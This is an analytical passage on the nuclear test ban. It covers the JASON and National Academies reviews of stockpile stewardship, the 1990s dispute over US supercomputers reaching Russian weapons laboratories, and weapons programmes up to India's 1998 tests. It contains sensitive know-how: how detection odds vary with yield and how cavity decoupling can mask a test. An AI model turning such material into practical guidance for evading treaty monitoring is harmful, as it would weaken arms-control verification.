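In JASON's study of August 1995, Drell and 13 colleagues, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin, examined each weapon type that the United States planned to keep and asked whether small tests would add to confidence in it. They also reviewed past faults that had required nuclear tests to resolve, and traced most of them to incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers had known less and had weaker computers. They gave small tests a lower priority than stockpile stewardship and simple increases in margin. They assumed that the United States would continue to develop no new designs, so their findings offer little evidence of what simulation could do for a state that wanted them. The detailed argument remained in a classified text.

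JASON drew criticism from both sides. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* complained that Drell had held the opposite view as recently as 1992. It also said the panel had hedged by conceding that small tests could add to confidence and that the United States might one day have to withdraw from the treaty. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* criticised an earlier JASON review of the stewardship programme, arguing that the Department of Energy had asked questions so narrow that the only possible answer was yes.

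The committee behind the 2002 review had to assess the technical concerns that senators had raised when they rejected the treaty in October 1999, including whether the United States could keep confidence in its weapons without tests, how well monitors could detect explosions and what other states might gain by testing in secret. John Holdren of Harvard chaired the committee, and its members included Garwin and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, according to the Acronym Institute's *US National Academy of Sciences Report on CTBT, July 31*. The committee concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons under the ban if it paid for the work and directed it properly. It did not fully assess the laboratories' new machines, and it assumed that the military would not ask for anything new.

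In 2012 another committee, led by Ellen Williams, the chief scientist of BP, updated the 2002 report. It found that the technical capabilities for maintaining weapons without tests were better than the 2002 committee had anticipated. Given money, modern factories and competent staff, it judged that weapons could be maintained this way for the "foreseeable future". The committee used that phrase to mean only that its members could not identify any development that would change their minds.

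The 2012 report drew on later work by JASON. In 2002 the laboratories estimated that a pit, the sealed plutonium core of a primary, would last more than 50 years. A 2007 JASON report, based on studies at Los Alamos and Livermore, raised the minimum to 85 to 100 years. This gave the laboratories decades more before they would have to replace old pits, which matters because every new pit carries some risk of differing from the tested original.

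JASON's 2009 work was less reassuring. The National Research Council cited it and a congressional commission when it warned that the uncertainties in assessments had been acceptable so far but would grow unless inspectors collected better data from ageing warheads. Funding for those inspections had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, although the government then promised to increase it.

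The four reviews agree closely, but they are not independent of each other. Garwin sat on both the 1995 and 2002 panels, and every panel relied on the same laboratories for its data. Most of the open evidence on simulation comes from the United States and was written to help the US government decide about the test ban. Its claims about Russia and China are the opinions of American experts who could not inspect those countries' simulation codes.

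### What a state could learn from secret tests

Both Academies committees compared what states with much test experience and states with little could learn from secret explosions. The table simplifies the 2012 version. In each row, a state could also do everything in the rows above, and a state with much experience could do everything a state with little could.

| Size of test | Could it stay hidden? | Little test experience | Much test experience |
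|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiment | Lawful | Simple, heavy fission weapons without boosting | Limited insight into boosted designs |
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Practice with weapons physics | Accident-safety tests, some corrections to codes, some unboosted designs |
| 1–100 tons | Perhaps, depending on the place | Accident-safety tests, work on unboosted designs | Weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
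| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Only with efforts at concealment, and not reliably | Better implosion designs | Compact weapons of up to a kiloton, further checks on codes |
| 1–10 kilotons | Unlikely | First steps towards boosted weapons, and eventually low-yield thermonuclear ones | Boosted and low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New configurations of both, and advanced strategic weapons |

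An experienced state learns more than a newcomer from the same explosion. A test with a yield of less than a ton can help it correct a computer code that already works fairly well, while a newcomer mostly gets practice. In 2002 the committee attributed the difference to a combination of test data, advanced instruments and sophisticated analysis.

Experience also helps a state hide a test. A newcomer may misjudge the yield and set off a much larger explosion than it planned, or build a cavity that leaks radioactive gas. Even an experienced state would struggle to hide a whole series, and states have usually needed several tests to trust a new weapon. The National Research Council estimated that, in hard rock that carries seismic waves well, the international network would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, the tester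 would have to stay below about 35 tons. At those odds, its chance of hiding three tests in a row would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent.

A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States once set off a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity, and the seismic signal resembled that of a 5.4-ton explosion. But suitable salt is rare, nobody has tried the technique with a nuclear explosion in hard rock, and the committee found the technique less and less credible as yields rose above a kiloton.

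Some people with weapons experience argued, to members of the 2012 committee or elsewhere, that very small tests would be worth having because they exercise the skills of testing. The directors of the American laboratories disagreed and said they would rather spend the same money on modelling and laboratory experiments. Their preference made sense for a country with America's archive of test data. The committee thought Russia might still benefit from very small tests, which it had used much more than the United States had in developing its weapons.

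Experienced states have relatively less to gain from tests large enough to prove a boosted or thermonuclear weapon. The National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that India or Pakistan could use such tests to improve its weapons much more, relative to what it already had, than Russia or China could with a similar number.

### Keeping a tested design

The reviews are most confident that a state can maintain a design it has already tested. Even in its last decade of testing, the United States conducted only about one test a year, for the whole arsenal, to check that its warheads worked, and it almost always used newly made ones. These tests could show that a factory had built the weapon properly, but they showed very little about ageing.

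The main check was, and still is, to take weapons apart. Every two years inspectors withdrew 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random. If a tenth of a large stock had a certain flaw, inspectors who took 22 warheads had about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one with the flaw, without an explosion. The laboratories could then replace the faulty part.

Dissenting weapons scientists worry more about what happens after the repair. In the 1980s, some of them argued that the laboratories might need nuclear tests to correct problems found in deployed weapons. The National Academies replied that almost all the cases these scientists cited either did not require a test or came from inadequate testing during development. All the failures had also appeared within three years of the weapon entering service, and the current weapons were much older than that.

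A more durable objection is that small changes build up. A supplier stops making an adhesive, a factory changes a process, an old part corrodes slightly, and each difference seems harmless. The 2002 committee expected such effects to be small but conceded that they were "not reliably calculable", and that defects from ageing might combine in ways nobody could specify in advance. It therefore asked for "change discipline", meaning that engineers should make only strictly necessary changes. The director of Los Alamos at the time of the treaty's signature accepted the stewardship programme but said that nothing replaces a test of the complete system, and that more tests would certainly increase confidence.

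Both sides accept that a test would add some confidence. They disagree about whether warheads repaired over decades will stay close enough to the tested originals, and whether scientists who have never seen a test will recognise when they have drifted too far. The second question is as much about skill as data. The record up to 2012 favours the reviewers. The laboratories had found and fixed significant faults, and their directors told the committee that they knew of no technical problem they could not resolve. The directors had an interest in saying so, but they also had a legal duty to report each year on whether a test was necessary, and they could have asked for one.

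### Modifying a tested design

The two Academies reports differ most on modification. In 2002 the committee regarded changes to the nuclear parts as a risk to avoid. By 2012 its successor considered them serious options, and it distinguished three ways to extend a warhead's life:

- **Refurbishment** keeps the nuclear parts or replaces them with nearly identical ones.
- **Reuse** brings in a pit or secondary parts from a different warhead that was once in service.
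- **Replacement** uses parts based on tested designs but different from them in some respects.

The committee thought that reuse and replacement could make warheads safer and more secure, or increase their margins, without a nuclear test. It added that some proposed improvements required more scientific understanding than anyone yet had, and that the laboratories would have to judge each improvement separately. The report shows what experts had come to regard as feasible, but not that the laboratories had certified a substantially different warhead.

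A state can also use its old test data to bring back weapons it has given up. According to the National Research Council, the stewardship programme had systematically organised the history of American testing, so the United States could recreate any capability it had once tested. The ban would therefore not stop it from bringing back a retired weapon type. The council thought Russia could likewise "almost certainly" field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on past designs.

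These findings give India's complaint considerable support. Ten years of better simulation had made American experts willing to consider a wider range of changes, but a state could consider them only if it had already tested something suitable. Holum's 1996 answer had left out this middle ground.

### Certifying a new design

The reviews support Holum's view on new designs. The 2002 committee did not believe stewardship would let the United States certify a new nuclear design without tests, unless it accepted much less confidence or returned to simpler single-stage weapons such as the type dropped on Hiroshima. The committee did not expect the laboratories' big new machines to change this, even if they worked as planned, so it rejected the fear that they would undermine the treaty.

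The 2012 committee was more optimistic about simulation but saw the same limit to it. It judged that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton each before they could rely on a strategic weapon outside the range of their earlier tests. Outside the Academies, Nelson (2003) warned in *Nuclear Bunker Busters, Mini-Nukes, and the US Nuclear Stockpile* that the new warheads then under discussion in Washington might require a return to testing.

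Critics of the ban mostly agree with this conclusion, and it is one reason they oppose the treaty. They want the United States to be free to develop a new weapon if it needs one. The reviewers answered that the United States could withdraw if that happened, and that until then the limit would also restrict its rivals. But the limit leaves states with very different choices, because the United States has tested a wide range of designs, China a narrower range and India very few.

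All these conclusions also depend on how much confidence a government demands. The American reviews covered what the United States would certify under its own high standards. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that other countries might accept less. Such a country could deploy an untested design with an M/U close to one, hoping it would work, and its enemies might have to assume that it would.

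## A case of attempted sharing: American supercomputers for Russian weapons laboratories

Russia could check its simulations against 715 past tests, but its computers were far slower than American ones. In the mid-1990s it tried to buy American supercomputers for its two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk). Russia said American negotiators had promised access to such machines if it signed the test ban. The United States denied this and refused to license the sales, but the laboratories got American computers anyway.

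### The disputed promise

Russian officials' descriptions of the promise varied. In December 1996 an official of the Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), which ran the laboratories, said the United States had pledged two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*, from late 1997, reports a weaker Russian claim, that American negotiators had "hinted" in 1995 that computer technology would become available.

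The Clinton administration denied both versions. On 27 October 1997, State Department spokesman James Rubin said that no American statement during the talks or since could fairly count as a commitment to provide such computers. He said the United States had offered extensive scientific exchange, but only at the unclassified level (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997)).

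A misunderstanding is plausible, because American officials did talk about sharing simulation methods with another rival. In October 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, said in Beijing that he had discussed "the possibility of exchanging information" on computer simulation, as far as security allowed, so that China would not need to test (Los Angeles Times, *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests*, 1994). If negotiators told the Russians something similar, Minatom could have mistaken an offer of seminars for an offer of supercomputers.

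The first applications to sell the laboratories computers, in late 1995, reportedly gave the purpose as monitoring pollution. This suggests there was no firm promise, because a ministry that believed it had a deal on weapons simulation would have had less reason to give a false purpose. However, American law gave it little chance of a licence if it told the truth.

### Why the United States controlled computers

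American export rules rated computers by their maximum speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A good desktop computer in 1997 reached about 300 MTOPS. Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told Congress in *Export Controls* (1997) that the thresholds for Russia dated from October 1995. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user, or one above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user or anyone involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. The same limits applied to China, India, Israel and Pakistan.

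The government chose 7,000 because it expected machines of that speed to be on sale around the world within two years. It knew that slower machines would be even harder to control, but it kept the lower threshold because it did not want to support certain military work. Under a separate rule, an exporter needed a licence for a computer of any speed if it knew or had reason to believe that the buyer would use it for work on nuclear explosives.

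Weapons simulation was one reason for the controls, alongside code-breaking and the design of advanced conventional weapons. A 1995 study for the administration concluded that designing advanced nuclear weapons required a computer of at least 1,500 MTOPS if the designers had test data, and that without test data no computer was likely to be fast enough. On that reasoning, a fast computer would help Russia much more than India, because Russia had far more test data.

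The test ban limited Russian laboratories' explosions, and American law limited their access to the computing power that might partly replace them. American laboratories faced only the test ban. In July 1996 the Department of Energy ordered what it called the world's fastest supercomputer from IBM to simulate nuclear detonations, as Tech Monitor reported. So part of the inequality that India blamed on the treaty came from national laws, which the United States could have changed without renegotiating the ban.

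### The refusal in October 1996

In the summer of 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to discuss the export of a Convex SPP 2000. He said it would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile, while the less powerful computers already awaiting licences would do civilian work. In a letter of 9 September he wrote that the SPP 2000 would "confirm the reliability" of the arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

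The word "reliability" made approval harder. Safety work keeps a warhead from exploding by accident, while reliability work makes sure it explodes with the intended force. The Department of Energy had assured Congress that cooperation with Russia did not extend to reliability.

The SPP 2000 would also have been much faster than the computers Russia's weapons laboratories already had. Its maker told GAO that it could reach 22,275 MTOPS, while the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group that opposed the exports, cites an earlier GAO figure of 35,000. Harold Johnson thought it unlikely that the laboratories had anything above about 3,500.

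The IBM machine then awaiting a licence ran at 780 MTOPS, well below either threshold. Officials worried about it because the buyer could raise its speed to 7,000 MTOPS or more by adding processors. In mid-October, after a meeting at the White House, the Commerce Department returned the applications "without action", which blocked the sales without formally denying them.

### How the machines reached the laboratories

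By then other machines were already in Russia. Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, had shipped four servers to Chelyabinsk-70 in September without a licence. The company said the buyer had told it the servers were for modelling water pollution, and that it had not known the site was nuclear. But the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* pointed out that in 1995 a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons".

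IBM's Russian subsidiary knew it was dealing with Arzamas-16. According to the Justice Department's statement, reprinted in the Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), the subsidiary had been negotiating with the laboratory since early 1995 through the laboratory's agent, Jet InfoSystems. In May 1996 the German government told IBM that it would not approve an export from Germany. Around that time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet, about a network of smaller computers. It also arranged for laboratory employees to see such a network working at a Japanese government facility.

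In September it sold Ofort 16 RS/6000 computers with two high-speed switches to connect them, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. Trucks delivered them from the Netherlands in early October, and one of the subsidiary's employees helped install them in November. Ofort then ordered a seventeenth, larger machine.

Mikhailov announced the purchases himself on 13 January 1997. He said the new machines were ten times more powerful than any Russia had owned before, and that they would help keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing. The seventeenth computer left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 in February.

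Reports differ on what else he said. Tech Monitor reported that he said the computers would make the arsenal safer, not more destructive. The Wisconsin Project reported that he also said Russia would go on designing warheads, now with simulated explosions. Both reports could be true, since a new warhead need not be more destructive. But even the more modest claim reported by Tech Monitor conflicted with American policy, which ruled out helping Russia make its weapons more reliable.

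The early reports, such as *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997), also differ from the later court case on the number and price of the machines.

| Account | Silicon Graphics machines at Chelyabinsk-70 | IBM machines | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, March 1997 | 4 | 1 | $650,000 and $7 million |
| Arms Control Today, late 1997 | 4 | 2 | Not given |
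| Washington File, August 1998 | Not covered | 17 | About $2.1 million |

Most of the difference in number probably comes from counting the 16 linked computers as one machine with 16 processors, but that does not explain the $7 million. The lower figure is more reliable because the company admitted to those sales in court.

Estimates of speed vary too. Diamond puts the combined speed of the four Silicon Graphics servers at more than 4,400 MTOPS, while the Wisconsin Project says each could reach that speed with extra processors. Harold Johnson estimated that all four would reach about 9,000 MTOPS in a single cluster.

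The 16 IBM computers together may have reached 10,000 MTOPS, or very roughly 600 each, about twice the speed of a good desktop computer. A threshold for single machines would not have covered them. The sale broke the law because of who the buyer was and what the seller knew about the buyer.

### Penalties and a settlement

On 31 July 1998 the IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum penalties, a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil fine of $171,000. The fines were about four times the revenue from the sales. According to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller 1998), prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in 2003 that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felony charges over its own exports and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines.

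Russia kept the computers and maintained that it had bought them legally. In autumn 1997 Mikhailov reportedly offered to move them to non-military sites under American monitoring, and Rubin said the United States could accept civilian use. But Russia then turned down an American request for an inquiry. By August 1998 it was refusing to return the 16 machines and said it did not know where the seventeenth was (Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998)).

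The two governments settled in September 1999. Minatom moved the 16 computers out of the weapons institute to a new "open computing centre" in the same city. In exchange, the Department of Energy helped pay for the centre, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), and by the end of 2000 it had spent about $1.2 million. The centre's staff modelled oil and gas problems and biological molecules, and developed banking software for an international bank.

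The centre's director told GAO that its part-time employees also did weapons-related work at the weapons design institute and drew salaries there. An official at Los Alamos, which gave the centre research contracts, said the contract work had improved the employees' computing skills. He meant that this made them more attractive to Western companies, but they could use the same skills at the institute. The settlement put the hardware in a civilian building but did not stop the people who used it from also doing weapons work.

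American experts disagreed about whether the machines still mattered by then. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, said nobody had devised an effective safeguard for a supercomputer in a country that wanted to use it for weapons (Lelyveld 1999). Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association replied that fast computers had become so widely available in three years that the ones in Sarov no longer mattered.

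The U.S. government was already relaxing its export rules. Congress had tightened them in November 1997 because of the Russian case and similar Chinese purchases, but in July 1999 President Clinton announced higher thresholds of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian users in Russia and 6,500 for military ones (Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*).

### What the United States shared with Russia and with its allies

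The scientific exchange that Rubin mentioned did take place, but its scope was narrow. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads and nuclear materials. They later added computation, experiments and materials, along with methods for monitoring the test ban. Scientists could exchange only unclassified information, and American agencies had to approve every topic. By January 1998 the group that dealt with computation had met once and the one on safety and security seven times, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1998). GAO found no cooperation with Russia, China, India, Israel or Pakistan on the reliability or performance of weapons.

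Even these exchanges helped the scientists who maintained Russia's weapons, according to Lev Ryabev, a senior Minatom official. In an interview published in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), he recalled that joint work on computing and modelling produced no practical solutions for warheads but deepened the laboratories' understanding of the underlying science. Ryabev had supported the programme and may have overstated its benefits, though he claimed only modest ones.

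The United States cooperated much more closely with its allies than with Russia. In May 1996, the same month Russia accepted a zero-yield ban, France and the United States secretly signed a pact to exchange information that would help both keep their arsenals effective without tests. Usborne (1996) reported that until then only Britain had a formal nuclear agreement with the United States, and British sources told him that the French one would never be as deep as theirs. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* instead describes the 1996 pact as an update of a 1985 agreement. It also notes that the pact's details remain secret, so outsiders cannot compare exactly what France received with what Russia was refused. Inside Defense reported that in 2010 Britain and France agreed to build a joint facility at Valduc, in France, to model the performance of their warheads.

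The contrast shows that the United States was willing to share stewardship methods with states whose weapons it did not fear. Russia asked for help with the same problem, but more reliable Russian warheads would have been a more dependable threat to the United States. This conflict of interest would have remained even if both sides had agreed about what the negotiators had said in 1995.

### Whether sharing would have satisfied the critics

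Russia did not make its membership depend on getting the computers. In 1997 an unnamed parliamentary source had suggested that Russia might not ratify the test ban if the United States kept refusing to supply them. President Yeltsin sent the treaty to parliament in November 1999, weeks after the settlement, and Russia ratified it the next year. But the 16 machines had already reached Arzamas-16 in October 1996, so the ratification does not show what Russia would have done if it had received none.

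In October 1994, when Perry raised the idea of exchanging simulation methods, a Chinese official told reporters that the five nuclear powers might like it, but that non-nuclear countries would probably oppose it as another form of proliferation. Better computers for Russia would also have strengthened Ghose's complaint about testing in laboratories.

Offering India the same help would have meant assisting a weapons programme that the United States wanted to stop, and a computer could not have supplied the test data that India lacked. The Russian dispute is one contested case in which a country that was behind in simulation asked for compensation, and the leading country's security rules were an obstacle. It is not evidence that sharing would have satisfied the states that called the test ban unequal, because nobody offered to share with them.

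## Weapons programmes since 1996: who was held back

In August 1996 Ghose predicted that states with large test archives would use simulation to reach a fourth generation of nuclear weapons. Thirty years later there is no public evidence that any state has built one. Those states have rebuilt and altered old warheads, and some are now designing replacements, but as far as outsiders can tell, each of these weapons derives from a device that its owner or an ally tested before the ban. India tested again in 1998, and its scientists still disagree about whether the most important device worked.

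### American warheads

The United States publishes far more about its warheads than any other nuclear state, so its record is the best evidence of what a state can do with simulation.

American engineers began by copying the W76, a submarine-missile warhead first deployed in 1978. In the new version, the W76-1, they kept the nuclear explosive package (the part that explodes) as close to the original as they could. Where they did not fully understand how a factory had made a material, they repeated the old process as exactly as possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. They did add some margin, for instance by improving the supply of boost gas.

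Congress first funded a bolder approach, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, in its budget for 2005. Linton Brooks, who then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said Cold War designers had worked "very close to performance cliffs", and he worried that small changes would pile up with each repair. The new warhead was meant to solve this with a design that had more margin. Its first version, the WR1, had the yield of the W76 warhead but the weight of the heavier W88. Designers used the extra weight for margin, easier manufacture and protection against unauthorised use. To avoid a nuclear test, they planned to keep the design a "close neighbor" of ones the United States had already tested.

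Critics saw no military need for the new warhead. They argued that engineers had found the early faults in the existing warheads long ago, while a new one would have its own faults, one of which might force the government to test. Congress gave NNSA no money for the project in the 2008 budget, and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009, so the laboratories never had to show that they could certify the warhead.

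Other programmes altered tested designs. For the W76-2, engineers disabled the secondary of the W76 so that only the primary explodes, which gives a much lower yield. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) explains that the B61-12 and B61-13 bombs use modified versions of the nuclear packages in two older bombs. It also describes the W87-1, a warhead for a new land-based missile, which will have a plutonium pit like that of the existing W87 and a primary design that the Department of Energy calls "well-tested". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, NNSA chose the W87-1 in 2018 after dropping a plan for a common warhead for land-based and submarine missiles, and expects it to cost about $16 billion.

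The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is the most ambitious of the approved programmes. Even so, The Washington Times (2024) reported that all its nuclear components will draw on designs that are in service or that the United States has tested.

| Warhead | Nuclear design | Kept, modified or replaced a tested design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | Rebuilt W76 | Kept | In service |
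| W88 Alt 370 | W88 with upgraded parts | Kept | Last unit finished December 2025 |
| W80-4 | Refurbished W80 | Kept | First unit due in 2027 |
| W76-2 | W76 with its secondary disabled | Modified | In service |
| B61-12 | Altered B61-4 package | Modified | Production finished |
| B61-13 | Altered B61-7 package | Modified | First unit finished May 2025 |
| WR1 | New design close to tested ones | Would have replaced one | Cancelled 2009 |
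| W87-1 | W87-like pit, well-tested primary | Replaces the W78, using tested designs | Due early 2030s |
| W93 | Parts drawn from deployed and tested designs | New warhead, using tested designs | Due mid-2030s |

The dates for the last two come from NNSA testimony to the Senate. Holum's assurance has held so far. The United States has fielded no warhead since 1996 that is publicly known to go beyond its tested designs. But the W93, like the warhead that Congress refused to fund in 2008, is a new warhead that stays close to tested ones. Better computers may have made lawmakers more comfortable with such a warhead. China's growing arsenal and the collapse of relations with Russia probably influenced them as much.

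NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) still calls for sustaining the stockpile without underground nuclear tests, while making at least 80 new pits a year. But the agency's ambitions have grown. Its administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" but would focus on producing weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes seven warhead programmes under way and a proposal in Congress to authorise up to two new or modified weapons.

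Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, also reports hints of three novel designs in the 2027 budget request. One is an air-delivered weapon, probably for destroying bunkers, and the other two may be a warhead for a new type of re-entry vehicle and a future submarine warhead. A novel weapon could still use an existing nuclear design. The Pentagon plans to examine several warhead options for the air-delivered weapon, and a bunker-buster could carry an old nuclear package in a stronger casing. If one of the three did need an untested primary, it would be the first real trial of Holum's claim.

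### The machines behind American confidence

American laboratories have acquired most of the equipment that India complained about. Besides the X-ray machines at Los Alamos, they have a gas gun in Nevada that fires projectiles at plutonium samples, and an underground laboratory there for subcritical experiments. For 2027, NNSA requested $4.57 billion for this research, along with weapon design and certification, up from $3.31 billion the year before.

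The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory that was only a plan when the treaty opened for signature, first achieved ignition in December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. That is a little less than the energy in a kilogram of TNT, and less than a millionth of the energy of a one-kiloton explosion. The shot gave designers a small sample of burning fusion fuel to compare with their codes, but it did not reproduce a boosted primary, where fission and fusion reinforce each other inside imploding metal.

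El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Livermore laboratory in California, ranked as the world's fastest in November 2024, at about 1.7 quintillion operations a second. That is about 170 billion times as fast as the mainframes on which Americans designed much of the current arsenal.

Experts disagree about how much confidence this has produced. Garwin, who sat on two of the review panels, argued that confidence in the old warheads would rise over time, because research kept showing that they aged more slowly than designers had feared. Sceptics reply, as the Congressional Research Service reports, that fitting a model to past tests is easier than predicting a future one. Pit lifetimes support Garwin, since the laboratories measured those directly. The sceptics' objection applies more to untested combinations of parts, and faster computers do not resolve it.

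### Russia, France and Britain

Russia has unveiled many new nuclear weapons since 1996, but most are delivery systems. The test ban does not cover flight tests of the Sarmat missile, the Avangard glide vehicle or the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, because these tests involve no nuclear explosion. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) attribute the delays in Russia's modernisation to sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine. The Sarmat is more than eight years late.

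Far less is public about the warheads inside these missiles. Since the dispute over the IBM machines, Russia has built its own supercomputers for the weapons laboratory at Sarov. It is also building a laser there, the UFL-2M, on a similar scale to the American one. Russia probably has little trouble maintaining old designs, given its large test archive. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has introduced a substantially different one.

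France provides the best example of a new warhead under the ban. It put one into service on air-launched missiles in 2009 and another on submarine missiles a few years later, and certified both without exploding the finished weapon. Both relied on a design concept with generous margins that France had tried in its last tests, in 1995 and 1996. Those six explosions may have contributed more to its later warheads than most of the 204 before them. To support the work, France built the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux and shares an X-ray facility at Valduc with Britain. It has introduced a submarine missile with an updated warhead and is developing another warhead, the TNA-2, for a future cruise missile.

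Britain conducted 45 tests, the same number as China, but since 1958 it has had American help with its weapons. It is developing a replacement warhead, Astraea, in parallel with the American W93, and both will use the Mk7 re-entry vehicle. In 2021 the British government raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many it holds. Having data from few tests seems to have mattered less to Britain than it would have to a state with no partner.

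### China: 45 tests and about 620 warheads

China's arsenal has grown faster than any other. The Pentagon put its warhead count in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s by 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 620 warheads, though it can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In its 2022 report it also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has since left that figure out.

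China roughly tripled its arsenal under a ban on testing, after only 45 tests. It could do this because a state can copy a working warhead without testing it again. China's tests in the 1990s helped it develop the warhead now on its DF-31 long-range missiles, and the same warhead, or a smaller one, may arm its newer missiles. This gives some support to the suspicion that China was finishing a programme before the deadline.

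Plutonium may limit the growth of China's arsenal more than the test ban does. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, or 2.9 kilograms each for 1,000 warheads. They judge that a much larger arsenal would require new production. China is building reactors and reprocessing plants that could supply the plutonium, though it says they are civilian.

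The ban has probably restricted the variety of China's warheads. A significantly different design would probably need more test explosions, according to the same authors. China could avoid further tests by putting a tested nuclear package into a simpler weapon and relying on simulation and subcritical experiments. If it wanted a low-yield warhead, it could disable the secondary of an existing one, as the United States did with the W76-2. China also has large laser facilities, and in January 2025 analysts of satellite images reported what looked like an even larger fusion laboratory at Mianyang, in Sichuan.

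It is uncertain how far those 45 tests took China. A common American view is that by about 1990 its warheads weighed around 500 kilograms and yielded hundreds of kilotons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, disputes this, relying on a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard who says he had unusual access to Chinese test data. Zhang concludes that the designs were considerably better. If he is right, China got more from each test than outsiders assumed, and the ban held it back less.

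The American government claims that China has also broken the ban. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had conducted a yield-producing nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless. The treaty's monitoring network detected two small seismic events near the Lop Nur test site on the day of the alleged test, but the CTBTO said they were far too small for it to identify the cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, could not rule out a small natural earthquake. Satellite images show a new tunnel and other construction at the site, which could be for a banned test or for lawful experiments.

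The United States has published no further evidence for its claim about future Chinese tests, and the accusation is too weak a basis for conclusions about what China lacks. JASON found that boost gas ignites at a yield of around 500 tons. If China were willing to risk discovery for tests of that size, it would presumably be missing something about boosting that its archive and computers could not supply.

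### India's 1998 tests

India announced five explosions at Pokharan in May 1998. Three devices went off together on 11 May, and two more on 13 May.

| Device | Announced yield |
|---|---|
| Two-stage thermonuclear device | 45 kilotons |
| Fission weapon for aircraft or missiles | 12 kilotons |
| Experimental fission device | 0.3 kilotons |
| Experimental fission device | 0.5 kilotons |
| Experimental device using uranium-233 | 0.2 kilotons |

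Indian scientists said they had deliberately reduced the yield of the thermonuclear device, and that the design could reach 200 kilotons. The government said the tests had given them data for designing weapons of various yields and would help them develop a sound ability to simulate weapons on computers. It said they could also carry out subcritical experiments if needed. India then stopped testing. Less than two years earlier, Ghose had attacked the treaty for letting countries develop weapons without test explosions, which India now claimed it could do too.

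The claim depends mostly on the thermonuclear device. India had two useful results for simple fission weapons, from 1974 and 1998, and such weapons need little testing. It had only one result for two-stage thermonuclear weapons. Scientists can adjust a computer code until it matches a single explosion, but this does not show that the code would correctly predict a different one, especially one designed for more than four times the yield.

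Doubts about the device appeared within months. The three announced yields for 11 May add up to about 57 kilotons, while several foreign seismologists estimated a total of 10 to 20. Indian scientists replied that waves from the simultaneous explosions had interfered with one another and made the signal look weaker.

The dispute became harder to dismiss in 2009, when K. Santhanam, who had directed preparations at the test site, said publicly that the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. Among other evidence, he pointed out that the fission weapon had left a crater while the shaft of the thermonuclear device had survived largely intact. P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said the tests had been hasty. R. Chidambaram and Anil Kakodkar, who had led the weapon scientists in 1998, stood by the official figure. They cited measurements of radioactive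 material from the site and said that differences in the rock explained the surface effects.

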